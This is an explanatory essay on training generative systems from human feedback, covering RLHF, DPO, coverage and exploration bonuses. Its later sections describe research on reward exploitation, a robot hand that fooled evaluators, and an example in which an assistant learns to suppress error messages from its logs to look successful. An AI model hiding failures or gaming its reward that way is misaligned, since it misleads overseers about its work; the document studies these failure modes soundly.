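# Can audience reactions teach a generative system what good output is?

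## From audience reactions to a training signal

A generative system, or generator, is a program that produces text, images, music or other work on request. Developers usually train it first to imitate a large body of existing work, then adjust it based on how people react to its output: which of two answers they prefer, whether they click thumbs up or thumbs down, and whether they come back. An evaluator is anyone whose reaction is recorded this way, whether a hired rater, a product's user or a member of an audience. How far these reactions can teach a generator what good work is remains an open question, given that people can only react to what it has already made.

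Douglas Eck, who led Magenta, Google's open-source project for making art and music with machine learning, suggested in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Can Write Beautiful Songs* (2017) that a generative model might learn from its audience. An artist makes a piece with the model, releases it, and hears back "that was good, that was bad". Eck said the artist can learn from that, and perhaps the model can too, if an algorithm uses the audience's verdicts to set the model's parameters. He compared this to the Beatles, whose albums kept changing as the band learned from peers and crowds. He said Magenta was already working on the idea, and experiments with audience reactions followed. Two months earlier, on a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator (2017), he had half-jokingly proposed building a viral mobile app filled with generated art and music, tracking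 what people like as a recommendation service does, and using that signal to improve the models. He said he did not yet know how to do this.

According to the same podcast, untrained listeners sometimes voted Magenta's generated tunes "more Bach-y" than Bach. Eck denied that the tunes were better than Bach. His explanation was that a model with limited memory keeps the main ways in which pieces vary and loses the rest, so it gives "more a caricature than a sample". Similarly, a Magenta model trained on people's doodles drew roughly the average cat when sampled with little randomness. Eck offered this as an account of what such models learn, not as an objection to learning from audiences, which he went on to recommend.

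He did not say which listening test he had in mind, but one in a paper he co-wrote, first presented at a 2017 conference, gives an idea of what such a test can detect. In *Counterpoint by Convolution*, Huang, Cooijmans and colleagues (2019) built a system that fills in missing notes in four-part chorales. They asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk which of two 34-second fragments sounded more like Bach. Some fragments were by Bach, some were written by the system in a single pass, and some were written by the system repeatedly erasing and rewriting parts of its own score. Over 96 ratings, listeners preferred both Bach and the rewritten fragments to the single-pass ones, and showed no significant preference between Bach and the rewritten fragments. But about 32 ratings per pairing is too few to conclude that listeners cannot tell those two apart.

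### One training cycle

The standard way to turn reactions into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set the pattern. A person compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, and those choices replaced the score that a game or simulator would normally supply. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the same approach to text. The simplest form of the cycle runs as follows.

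1. A request arrives, for example "write a short melody".
2. The generator produces two outputs for that request. (The 2019 work on text used four.)
3. An evaluator chooses the better one. This choice is a comparison, and the developers store it with the request and the outputs.
4. The developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict such choices by giving every output a numerical score.
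5. They adjust the generator so that its outputs score higher, and start again with fresh outputs from the adjusted generator.

The repetition matters in practice. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that comparisons are most useful when the outputs come from the generator being trained or a closely related one. Lambert also mentions that the data collection for Meta's Llama 2 had 14 stages.

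The fourth step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An output that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that leads by three points has a 95 per cent chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change them. To fit the reward model, developers search for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes this as maximising the average logarithm of the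 Bradley-Terry probability over all recorded pairs.

The resulting number measures only preference, because that is all the choices can reveal. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes r as a hidden "true reward" that represents human preferences. If listeners pick the caricature over the chorale, the reward model will score the caricature higher, and that will count as a correct fit. The formula also assumes that each output has one score for everybody. In *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback in text generation, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues concede that people often give contradictory feedback on the same output and that a single function may fail to capture this.

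### The penalty for moving away

In the fifth step developers do not simply chase the highest score. They keep a copy of the generator as it was before training on feedback, the reference model, and charge a price for departing from it. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to output y, and q(y) for the probability under the adjusted generator. The goal is to choose q so as to maximise

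(average reward under q) − β × KL(q‖p)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q(y)/p(y)). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows as q puts more probability on outputs that p considers unlikely. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

Eck's group had already used this device without an audience. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu, Eck and colleagues (2016) took a melody generator trained on 30,000 songs and rewarded it for following rules inspired by a composition textbook, such as staying in key and not repeating a note excessively. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63 per cent to almost nothing. When they removed the penalty and trained on the rules alone, the reference model gave the new melodies' notes an average probability of around 0.026, roughly what notes picked at random from the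 38 available actions would get. By that measure, the generator had lost everything it had learned from real songs. A second experiment, on drug-like molecules, showed that a generator can exploit a written reward. It could collect reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule N, or long chains of carbon, until the researchers penalised both. On the podcast, Eck said the set-up could take any source of numerical reward, and his audience proposal amounts to using listeners as that source.

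The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) credits to Korbak and colleagues:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals β log Z − β × KL(q‖q*), where q* is the distribution just given. The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when q equals q*, so q* maximizes the objective. In q*, each output's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A large β keeps the generator close to its old distribution, while a small one lets the reward dominate.

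Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the two sets of probabilities: r(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. In a comparison between two outputs for the same request, the Z terms cancel. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned this into a method, DPO, that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the generator directly until its probability ratios account for the evaluators' choices. Developers can run DPO on a fixed set of old comparisons, which is cheaper, but the judgments then cover only the outputs in that set.

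An example with invented numbers shows what the formula does. Suppose a generator can answer a request with only three melodies, A, B and C. A and B are ordinary, but C is unusual, and the reference model produces it once in a hundred attempts. Evaluators who heard all three would like C best by a wide margin, so the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3.

| Melody | Reference probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 | New probability, β = 0.5, if nobody heard C and the reward model scores it 0 |
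|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 32% | 8% | 17.2% |
| B | 39% | 1 | 57% | 38% | 82.5% |
| C | 1% | 3 | 11% | 54% | 0.3% |

With accurate rewards the method works very well. At β = 1 the generator writes C, the best melody, eleven times as often as before, and at β = 0.5 C becomes its most common answer. But the reward model can misjudge C even if the evaluators make no mistakes. If they judge twenty pairs, they hear forty melodies, and the chance that none of the forty is C is 0.99 to the fortieth power, about 67 per cent. A reward model with no comparison involving C has to extrapolate from other melodies. The last column shows what happens if it gives C a reward of 0, the same as A. Training then makes C rarer than it was at the start, and the chance that nobody hears it in the next round of twenty pairs rises to 89 per cent.

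### What counts as a reaction

Reactive feedback is feedback about an existing output that the evaluator has seen or heard. Fernandes and colleagues formally define a feedback function as one that takes a request and one or more outputs and returns a score, a ranking or a comment, so the definition covers only outputs that have already been produced.

Researchers also use the word "reactive" in a narrower sense. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions. On one of these, engagement, feedback is "reactive" if the person is answering a query from the system, as a hired rater does, and "proactive" if the person volunteers it. On their account, an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer is closer to proactive feedback, although it is a reaction in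 the everyday sense.

Their distinction has statistical consequences. Designers know how they picked the outputs that the system asks about, but people who volunteer feedback choose what to comment on. Metz and colleagues suggest that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably signals a very good or very bad response. Silence is then hard to interpret, since the user may have agreed with the response or closed the window.

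Another of their dimensions is closer to the sense used here. It separates feedback on behaviour that the person has observed from feedback on hypothetical behaviour. A rating of a chatbot's answer is feedback on observed behaviour, while a model answer that someone writes from scratch, or a general rule about how to answer, is feedback on hypothetical behaviour. Metz and colleagues note that observed feedback by its nature comes from what the generator already tends to do, whereas hypothetical feedback can concern anything.

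Most of the reactions developers collect are observed, and each carries little information. Lambert describes common interfaces in which users compare two chatbot answers side by side or give a thumbs up or down. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures for each request and records which one the user selects. In some early work at Anthropic, raters could express eight degrees of preference, but these were reduced to better or worse for training the reward model.

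### Recognising is easier than producing

The field settled on such thin data for a good reason. People can often recognise good work that they could neither produce nor describe. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) devote most of their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, to what goes wrong, but they acknowledge that RLHF has an advantage because identifying good behaviour is easier than demonstrating it or writing a formula for it. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why comparison data works so well.

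On the podcast, Eck wanted to reward music for being "shimmery", which he tried to describe as "really fast changing small local changes", but he conceded that he would need a rule that could measure this in the output. Listeners can compare two clips without such a rule. In the melody experiment by Jaques and colleagues, people on Mechanical Turk gave 192 ratings of which of two melodies they preferred. They clearly favoured melodies from the rule-trained generators over those from the original one, though the task did not require them to know the rules. In the chorale test, listeners who presumably could not write four-part counterpoint ranked the system's two ways of working in the same order as the researchers' statistical measure did.

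If people are better at recognizing good output than producing it, a generator trained on their reactions can become better at the task than they are, which would be much harder if it were trained on their own attempts. This is the strongest argument for Eck's proposal, and any criticism of it has to be consistent with these results. But the argument concerns people's ability to distinguish between outputs they are shown. Lambert points out that the answer chosen in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, and that sometimes every option is wrong.

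### Three gaps

A good quality can fail to reach the training signal in three different ways, which call for different remedies.

Some good outputs are never shown to anyone. The evaluators had sound taste and would have chosen melody C, but they never heard it. Repeating the cycle helps when each round moves the generator closer to such outputs, and fails when it moves the generator further away. Theorists have since proved that this problem can occur. The obvious remedy is to show people more unusual outputs.

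People cannot judge some other qualities from the output alone, however many outputs they see. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using evaluators who saw only flat images of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same to evaluators as reaching for it. Readers have the same difficulty judging a summary of a long document they have not read. Showing evaluators stranger outputs would not help in these cases. They need more information, such as another camera angle or the source text.

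An evaluator also cannot yet recognise some merits, even with the right output and all the relevant facts. *DeepBach* (2016), which describes another chorale generator, includes a test in which 1,272 people heard single extracts and voted "Bach" or "Computer". Listeners with more musical expertise voted more accurately. Everyone had access to the same sound, so the difference in accuracy came from the listeners. Telling an imitation from an original is not the same as judging merit, so the result shows only that the ability to hear the necessary distinctions can depend on training.

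Taste also changes over time. The podcast opened with a passage from the musician Brian Eno that Eck had used to close a talk. Eno predicts that whatever people find ugly about a new medium, such as the distortion of CDs or the crude sound of 8-bit machines, will become its signature, and that people will cherish it once they can avoid it. Eck quoted this to make the point that engineers and artists want different things from a tool. His example was NSynth, Magenta's sound generator, whose notes trail off into ringing, detuning and rushes of noise. He reported that musicians with long experience of working with sound found these failures fascinating, in a way that was hard to describe to anyone who had not played with them. This is an anecdote, and musicians who seek out an experimental tool are not a random sample. But if he was right, training on the votes of general listeners in 2017 might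 well have removed those sounds.

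## Theory: good outputs that no one is shown

Suppose a generator writes a melody in some unusual scale once in every 100,000 attempts, and evaluators would love it. The developers collect judgments on 50,000 pairs, so people hear 100,000 melodies. The chance that none of them uses the scale is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or about 37 per cent. The chance that exactly one does is also about 37 per cent, and in that case the developers have only one comparison involving the scale. Even if that melody's reward is a full point higher than the other's, it will lose more than a quarter of the time, leaving one loss as the only data on the scale.

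More judgments help only slowly, since cutting the chance of missing a good output entirely from 37 to 5 per cent takes three times as many pairs. An output ten times rarer needs ten times as many pairs for the same chance. These figures assume that the generator stays fixed, but training changes it. Perhaps training on ordinary melodies makes the unusual ones more common before anyone has heard them.

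### A case where training stalls

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this may not happen. Their Proposition 2.1 covers online DPO, where the developers collect one comparison per round and refit the generator to all the choices so far. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a case in which the generator can stay at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of the penalised objective for ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds.

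The case has only two possible outputs, a rare one with reward 1 and a common one with reward ½. The reference model produces the rare one with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), which is one in 518 when β = 0.02. The trained generator can only be the reference model or the ideal solution of the penalised objective. At β = 0.02, the ideal solution would produce the rare output about 140 million times for every common one.

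1. In the first round both outputs come from the reference model. The chance that both are the common one is (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε.
2. The evaluator then has to choose between two copies of the same output. Either form of the generator accounts for this choice equally well, so the data give no reason to move. The proof settles the tie in favour of the reference model.
3. The second round therefore starts exactly where the first did. The chance that every round goes this way is still about 37 per cent after 1/(2ε) rounds, which is the number in the theorem.

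A generator that stays at the reference model gets a reward of about ½ and no penalty. The ideal generator gets a reward of about 1 and a penalty of β × log(1/ε), which equals 1/8 by construction, so its net reward is about 7/8. When ε is small, the true shortfall is close to 3/8. The theorem uses only 1/8 so that it holds across its whole range of β.

| β | How often the reference model produces the better output | Rounds for which training can stall |
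|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | about 134,000 |

In this example, the generator stays at the reference model until it samples the better output, whatever β is. The wait depends only on how rare that output is, so a weaker penalty does not itself slow the search. β determines how rare an output can be and still be worth the penalty for moving to it. Developers who choose a small β hope for outputs far from what the generator already produces, which are the ones it is least likely to sample.

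The result is a worst case, and Xie and colleagues relied on several special conditions to get it. The two outputs have nothing in common, so feedback on one gives no information about the other. The generator can't move gradually towards the better output and must either switch to it or stay where it is. Ties always go the wrong way. The stall happens in about 37 per cent of cases, and in the other 63 per cent the rare output turns up in time. Even then, it beats the common one in only 62 per cent of comparisons, and if the first vote goes against it, the reference model fits the record better than the ideal generator does.

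Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, object that this kind of worst case cannot describe the conditions in which DPO works in practice, when evaluators have already seen enough for training to get started. They also say β is usually set between 0.01 and 0.1. The theorem is alarming at the low end of that range, but at 0.1 it no longer applies, and its formula would give fewer than two rounds. The theorem establishes that sampling from the current generator is not guaranteed to find good outputs in general, but how often real generators get stuck like this is an empirical question.

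### Coverage

In this example, the reference model lacks coverage of the better output. Theorists measure coverage by dividing the probability that a target generator gives to an output by the probability that the output appears in the material evaluators judge. They use the largest such ratio, and a smaller value means better coverage. For melody C in the earlier example, which accurate rewards raised from 1 to 54 per cent of the output at β = 0.5, the ratio is 54. In the two-output case with β = 0.01, it is about 268,000.

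In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) made coverage central to an early argument for collecting feedback during training. They argue that existing methods are sure to reach the best generator only if the comparisons evenly cover the whole space of requests and responses, which is extremely hard because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10 to the power of 470 possible answers that are 100 fragments long, too many for any pool of evaluators to sample evenly.

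Some methods need less coverage than others. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare DPO on a fixed set of comparisons with the older two-stage procedure, which trains a reward model on the same comparisons and then uses it to score new outputs from the generator. DPO needs what they call global coverage, which means the ratio stays bounded for every generator that training might produce. The two-stage procedure needs only local coverage, which means the ratio stays bounded for generators within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

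The difference arises because DPO adjusts the generator using only the outputs in its data. Probability can drift to outputs that nobody rated, and the DPO loss does not measure this drift. The two-stage procedure keeps sampling from the generator as it changes, so the KL penalty can discourage the drift. But both procedures in this comparison learn from the same previously collected human judgments. The reward model scores the new outputs, and no person hears them.

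Local coverage can also be poor. A generator could devote a tenth of its output to something the reference model produces once in 220,000 attempts and still have a KL divergence below 1, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. Since the penalty does not guarantee a reasonably small local ratio, Song and colleagues treat this as an assumption that developers have to make.

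### What fresh feedback adds

If people judge new outputs in every round, coverage can improve as training proceeds. Suppose evaluators like syncopation, each syncopated bar adds one point of reward, and melodies A, B and C have zero, one and three such bars. A reward model that learns this pattern from comparisons of A and B alone will give C a score of 3 before anyone has heard it. One round of training at β = 0.5 then makes C the most common output, so the next batch of pairs will almost certainly include it.

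Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards are a weighted sum of known features of the output, as in the syncopation example. They show that if each batch of comparisons is large enough, every update improves the generator's coverage of the ideal generator. This makes the next batch more informative and the next update more accurate, so the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor determined by the batch size.

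Fresh batches can require far fewer comparisons than a fixed dataset. Kim and colleagues find that the number a fixed dataset needs grows with the coverage threshold divided by the square of the permitted error. With fresh batches, the threshold is multiplied only by a logarithm. Ignoring constants, if the threshold is 10,000, the permitted error is 0.1, and the ideal generator is 5 units from the starting point on their scale, a fixed dataset needs about a million comparisons and fresh batches need about 39,000. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may do best to use most of their comparisons early, when coverage is bad, and at the end, when precision matters.

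But the threshold of 10,000 comparisons remains, because the first batch has to come from the initial generator, and with fewer comparisons the proof doesn't guarantee that the first update will be an improvement. Fresh feedback can amplify an initial improvement but doesn't provide one. The outcome also depends on the pattern the reward model learns. In the earlier version of the melody example, the reward model had found no such pattern, and training made C rarer.

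### Exploring on purpose

Every method so far relies on passive exploration, in which evaluators see unusual outputs only when the generator happens to produce them. The alternative is to seek those outputs out. Xie and colleagues measure how much this could help with coverability, the coverage ratio that the best possible choice of outputs to show would achieve, whether or not any generator would make that choice on its own. In the two-output case, the best choice is to show each output half the time. No generator can give an output a probability above 1, so the ratio is at most 2, compared with 268,000 when outputs are drawn from the reference model at β = 0.01.

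Their algorithm, XPO, tries to capture this gain with what they describe as a one-line change to online DPO.

1. The developers start with the reference model as the current generator and an empty record of comparisons.
2. For each request, they draw one output from the current generator and one from the reference model.
3. An evaluator chooses between the two, and the developers add the choice to the record.
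4. They refit the generator by minimising the sum of two terms. One is the ordinary DPO loss, which is small when the generator's probabilities account for the recorded choices. The other is α × Σ log q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the refitted generator would give to output y, and the sum runs over all the outputs that the reference model has contributed so far.
5. After the last round, they keep whichever of the successive generators scores best on separate validation data.

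The second term in step 4 is the exploration bonus, and α sets its strength. Since the developers are minimising, the bonus favours making the reference model's typical outputs less likely. Probabilities must add up to one, so other outputs become more likely, and the DPO loss discourages shifting probability to those that evaluators have already rejected. The bonus doesn't account for whether the outputs that become more likely are any good.

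Reinforcement learning researchers call the reasoning behind this "optimism in the face of uncertainty." The generator acts as though untried options were as good as the evidence allows. If they are, it gets a high reward. Otherwise, the evaluators reject them and the record improves. The formula for the reward that corresponds to a given generator shows this optimism: r(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. If a familiar output's reward is already known, lowering its probability q(y) must raise Z, which amounts to a belief that more reward is available somewhere.

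In the two-output case, the bonus solves the problem in the second round. After the first round, the record contains one comparison between two copies of the common output, so the DPO loss is still tied. The ideal generator almost never produces the common output, so the bonus breaks the tie in that generator's favour, and the evaluator then hears the rare output. If there were a third output, equally rare but much worse, the bonus could have led the generator to produce that one first.

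For more realistic cases, Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds XPO needs grows with coverability divided by the square of the permitted error, however badly the reference model covers the best outputs. The proof assumes that training can reach the ideal generator and that the developers find the true minimum in step 4, which Xie and colleagues expect to get harder as β shrinks. The number of rounds also still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

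### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in three rounds of training. They used a preference model, a program trained to pick the better of two answers, in place of people. They then tested the results on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which another language model judges a chatbot's answers. The model trained with XPO scored 29.35 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.33 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained without the bonus fell from 77.8 per cent after the first round to 72.9 after the third, while the XPO model fell only from 76.6 to 76.0.

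These gains are small, and Xie and colleagues, who call their evaluation preliminary, warn that changing the random seed can shift win rates on the two chat benchmarks by 3 or 4 points. XPO was also slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first round, when its bonus was strongest. A cruder form of exploration did about as well. An existing model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard after its developers generated eight answers to each request and compared the best with the worst, using four times as many answers in all as XPO.

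The experiment also did not recreate the situation that the bonus was designed for. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1, outside the range in which their stalling theorem applies, and switched the bonus off for the last of the three rounds. They drew both answers from the current generator, although they note in their paper that this can lead to inadequate exploration when β is small. The experiment shows that the bonus does no obvious harm in an ordinary training run and may help a little.

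Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a reason to depart from the written algorithm on that last point. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, they argue that drawing one of the two answers from the reference model wastes comparisons, because a predictable result provides little information. Suppose two good outputs have rewards of 6 and 7, and developers compare each with a poor output whose reward is 0. The good outputs win 99.75 and 99.91 per cent of the time, so in 10,000 comparisons each, the first would lose about 25 times and the second about 9. In a direct comparison between the two, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time. In the paper's test without a bonus, drawing both answers from the current generator led after three rounds to a 91.2 per cent win rate against the starting model, compared with 89.4 per cent when one answer came from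 the starting model.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent during training. The first opponent is the reference model. After each block of rounds, the newly trained generator becomes the next opponent, which keeps contests close enough to be informative. The bonus rewards a high predicted chance of beating the opponent, which cannot exceed 1, whereas earlier bonuses reward a high predicted score. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of comparisons grows with the seventh power of the reward range rather than exponentially. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also criticizes the exponential guarantees of earlier methods and proposes a different sampling scheme with a polynomial bound.

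Chen and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, this time with a reward model in place of people. They tested the resulting models on held-out requests, judged by the same reward model, and on public benchmarks, judged by an outside language model.

| Test | No bonus | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2 | 27.33 | 29.35 | not tested |
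| Xie and colleagues: Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues: held-out requests, win rate | 72.37 | 73.01 | 73.33 |
| Chen and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2 | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
| Chen and colleagues: MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

XPO's lead of about two points on AlpacaEval 2 recurred in this second experiment, which makes chance a less likely explanation. When the reward model used in training was the judge, the three methods scored within a point of each other. Both bonuses also made answers about 4 per cent longer, which is an unwanted kind of novelty. Chen and colleagues explain that a generator can lower the probability of its earlier answers by learning to write longer ones.

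Researchers dispute whether all such bonuses lead to exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine a common design that trains the reward model both to fit the evaluators' choices and to maximise the best achievable value of the penalised objective. They prove that with the usual KL penalty, this bonus has no effect on the resulting generator. The best achievable value is β log Z, and the reward model can raise it without limit by adding the same constant to every score, which changes neither the predicted choices nor the generator. They also show that with several other penalties, the bonus pulls the generator back towards the reference model.

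Li and colleagues attribute this design to two methods that other groups published at about the same time as XPO, and they discuss XPO alongside those methods. But XPO's bonus, as written, acts directly on the generator's probabilities, which don't change when a constant is added to the scores. It also meets Li and colleagues' condition for a genuine exploration bonus, which is that the bonus should push the generator more strongly towards rarer outputs. They report that their own bonus, which builds in this condition, outperformed XPO and the two other methods and led the generator to sample more of the answers the reference model rarely gives.

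Other theorists remove the dependence on coverage in other ways. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses exploration bonuses for generators that must maximise reward within a limit, such as a cap on harmful content. Kim and colleagues use no bonus. They draw half of each batch from the current generator and half from a fixed selection of requests and outputs, chosen before training to span the relevant features as evenly as possible. In theory, two rounds are then enough. But the developers need to know the relevant features in advance and compute a selection for every possible request.

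### What exploration leaves unsolved

All of these guarantees define good output by the evaluator's taste. Kim and colleagues state that if the source of feedback is not exact, the learned preferences will converge to those of the source. Suppose that in the two-output case the rare output really is better, but evaluators find it strange and choose as if its reward were 0. XPO would still show it to them in the second round. They would vote against it 62 per cent of the time, and the generator would learn to avoid it. This would count as success by the formal standard, although exploration would have replaced a lack of evidence about the better output with a record of people rejecting it.

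Xie and colleagues are hopeful about exploration because of cases where this is less of a worry, such as proofs and computer programs. They suggest that a generator could gradually go beyond what people can do by repeatedly proposing new proofs or programs for them to check. That is plausible where a checker can correctly judge something it has never seen before. It is much less clear for music, where listeners may need time to hear what is good in an unfamiliar sound.

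Using a program in place of human judges raises a separate difficulty. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, a program judged the outputs that exploration produced during training, based on human judgments of other outputs. An exploration bonus steers the generator towards outputs unlike those it usually produces, and the program may have the least evidence for judging these. If the program overrates them, further training can make the generator worse while its score rises, a problem known as overoptimisation.

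Song and colleagues show that, in theory, extrapolation can help or harm. Several teams had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one. Song and colleagues prove that this apparent fault can be desirable. If both answers in a comparison are mediocre, and the model has learned features that the best answer shares, probability can move from both to a better answer that is not in the data. But if the model treats every answer as a separate case, DPO can raise the probability of bad answers. In the melody example, the result depends on whether the reward model has learned syncopation as a feature.

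Chen and colleagues consider benchmarks with an outside judge uninformative, because in real use the same people would give the feedback and assess the result. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare algorithms. An outside judge is more useful for checking whether a method discovers good outputs, because the reward model that guided training would repeat its mistakes when grading the result. Even with an outside judge, a win rate averages over many answers, so it can rise because ordinary answers become more polished. A direct test would start from outputs that people rate highly and the reference model almost never produces. It would then measure how often each method finds them and whether the reward model scores them as people do.

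## Theory: qualities that do not show in the output

Exploration can show evaluators every kind of output, but it does not help with qualities they cannot judge from the output alone, such as the accuracy of a summary whose sources they have not read. They may give an inaccurate summary a thumbs up because it seems accurate.

Under this condition, called partial observability, an evaluator sees only part of what the system did or of its consequences. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns under partial observability. They describe each episode on three levels.

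1. What happened: the full sequence of events s has a value G(s), the total reward the evaluator would give it with complete information.
2. What the evaluator observes: the events produce an observation o, such as a log file, and different events can produce the same one.
3. What the evaluator believes: from o, the evaluator forms a belief B(s|o), a probability for each sequence of events that might lie behind it.

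The evaluator values an observation at the average of G under this belief and chooses between two observations by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to these averages. Standard RLHF treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so the reward model learns how good each episode looks to the evaluator instead of how good it is. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, RLHF selects the system with the highest average apparent value.

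### An assistant that hides its errors

In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points. The assistant can also add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. Evaluators would dislike this if they knew about it, so a hidden failure loses one more point.

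A log that shows only the driver therefore has two possible explanations. Either the assistant stopped after the driver, which is worth 1 point, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth −5. The table compares a trusting evaluator, who gives the hidden failure a 50 per cent probability, with a suspicious one, who gives it 90 per cent. CUDA installs successfully 50 per cent of the time in the trusting evaluator's case and 10 per cent of the time in the suspicious evaluator's.

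| What the assistant does | True value, trusting case | Apparent value, trusting case | True value, suspicious case | Apparent value, suspicious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The trusting evaluator values the short log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. If the log shows an error message, the evaluator values the episode at −4. A hidden failure therefore scores two points higher than a reported one, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its failures. The incentive to hide them lasts until the evaluator's suspicion rises above 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

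RLHF can also reward the wrong behavior when evaluators suspect the assistant of hiding failures. If installing CUDA will probably fail, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but the resulting short log looks to evaluators like a cover-up. RLHF therefore selects an assistant that attempts the CUDA installation anyway and visibly fails nine times out of ten.

Lang and colleagues call the outcome with the trusting evaluator "deceptive inflation." A system shows it if, compared with the best possible system, evaluators overestimate its episodes by more on average and its apparent value is higher. The definition does not require intent to deceive. They call the outcome with the suspicious evaluator "overjustification." Here evaluators underestimate the system's episodes by less than they would the best possible system's, but its true value is lower. Lang and colleagues compare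 this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if RLHF selects a system that isn't truly the best and the truly best system doesn't have the highest apparent value. This follows because a system's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected system has a higher apparent value than the best one but a lower true value, so its average overestimate must be higher or its average underestimate must be lower. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same choices.

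The theorem does not establish how large the loss is or how often the two systems differ in practice. It also assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while training changes the assistant. In the example, an assistant that always tries CUDA and hides errors leaves a short log only after a failure. An evaluator who noticed this would be certain that a short log meant a hidden error, and hiding errors would no longer help the assistant. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value coincide for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the system behaves, though they call this case unrealistic. The harm from partial observability therefore depends partly on how quickly evaluators learn how the assistant behaves.

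### What a model of the evaluator's beliefs could recover

The evaluators of the simulated robot hand were right to value grasping, but the developers credited their praise to the wrong event. If the developers had known that the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the object, they could have credited the praise to grasping and trained the hand to do that.

Lang and colleagues examine how far this repair can go. With a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited comparisons, the evaluator's choices determine the value of every sequence of events, except for a harmless constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of all changes to the rewards whose effects average out to zero under every belief the evaluator can form. These changes don't affect any of the evaluator's choices, so no learning method can detect them without further assumptions.

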